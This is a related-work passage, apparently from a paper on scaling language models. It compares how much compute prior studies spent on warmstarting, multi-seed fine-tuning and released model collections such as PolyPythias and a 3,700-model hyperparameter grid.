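*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) chose the learning rate and batch size on small models and used a theoretical rule to scale these settings to larger ones, but still used roughly 39,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) kept to models of at most 1 billion parameters, which allowed more than 450 runs for an estimated 3,000 GPU-hours. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) plots distributions from about 1,000 runs of small non-language models, but reports that the 10 or 25 runs typical in practice give much rougher curves.

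Fine-tuning a model takes far less compute than pretraining one, so researchers can repeat it many times. But most of the fine-tuning studies from 2025 and 2026 changed only the random seed, so each tested a single training recipe.

Published collections of trained models let many users make comparisons without training the models themselves. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an earlier set of language models, giving 10 seeds at each of five sizes, and found that results were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Because each size has a single hyperparameter setting, the collection supports comparisons of training procedures but not of families. The 3,700 models from Li and colleagues come closer to a sample of a family, since they cover a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The researchers promised to release the losses and the models in stages, which would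 let others compute a distribution for any benchmark by running it on the released models.
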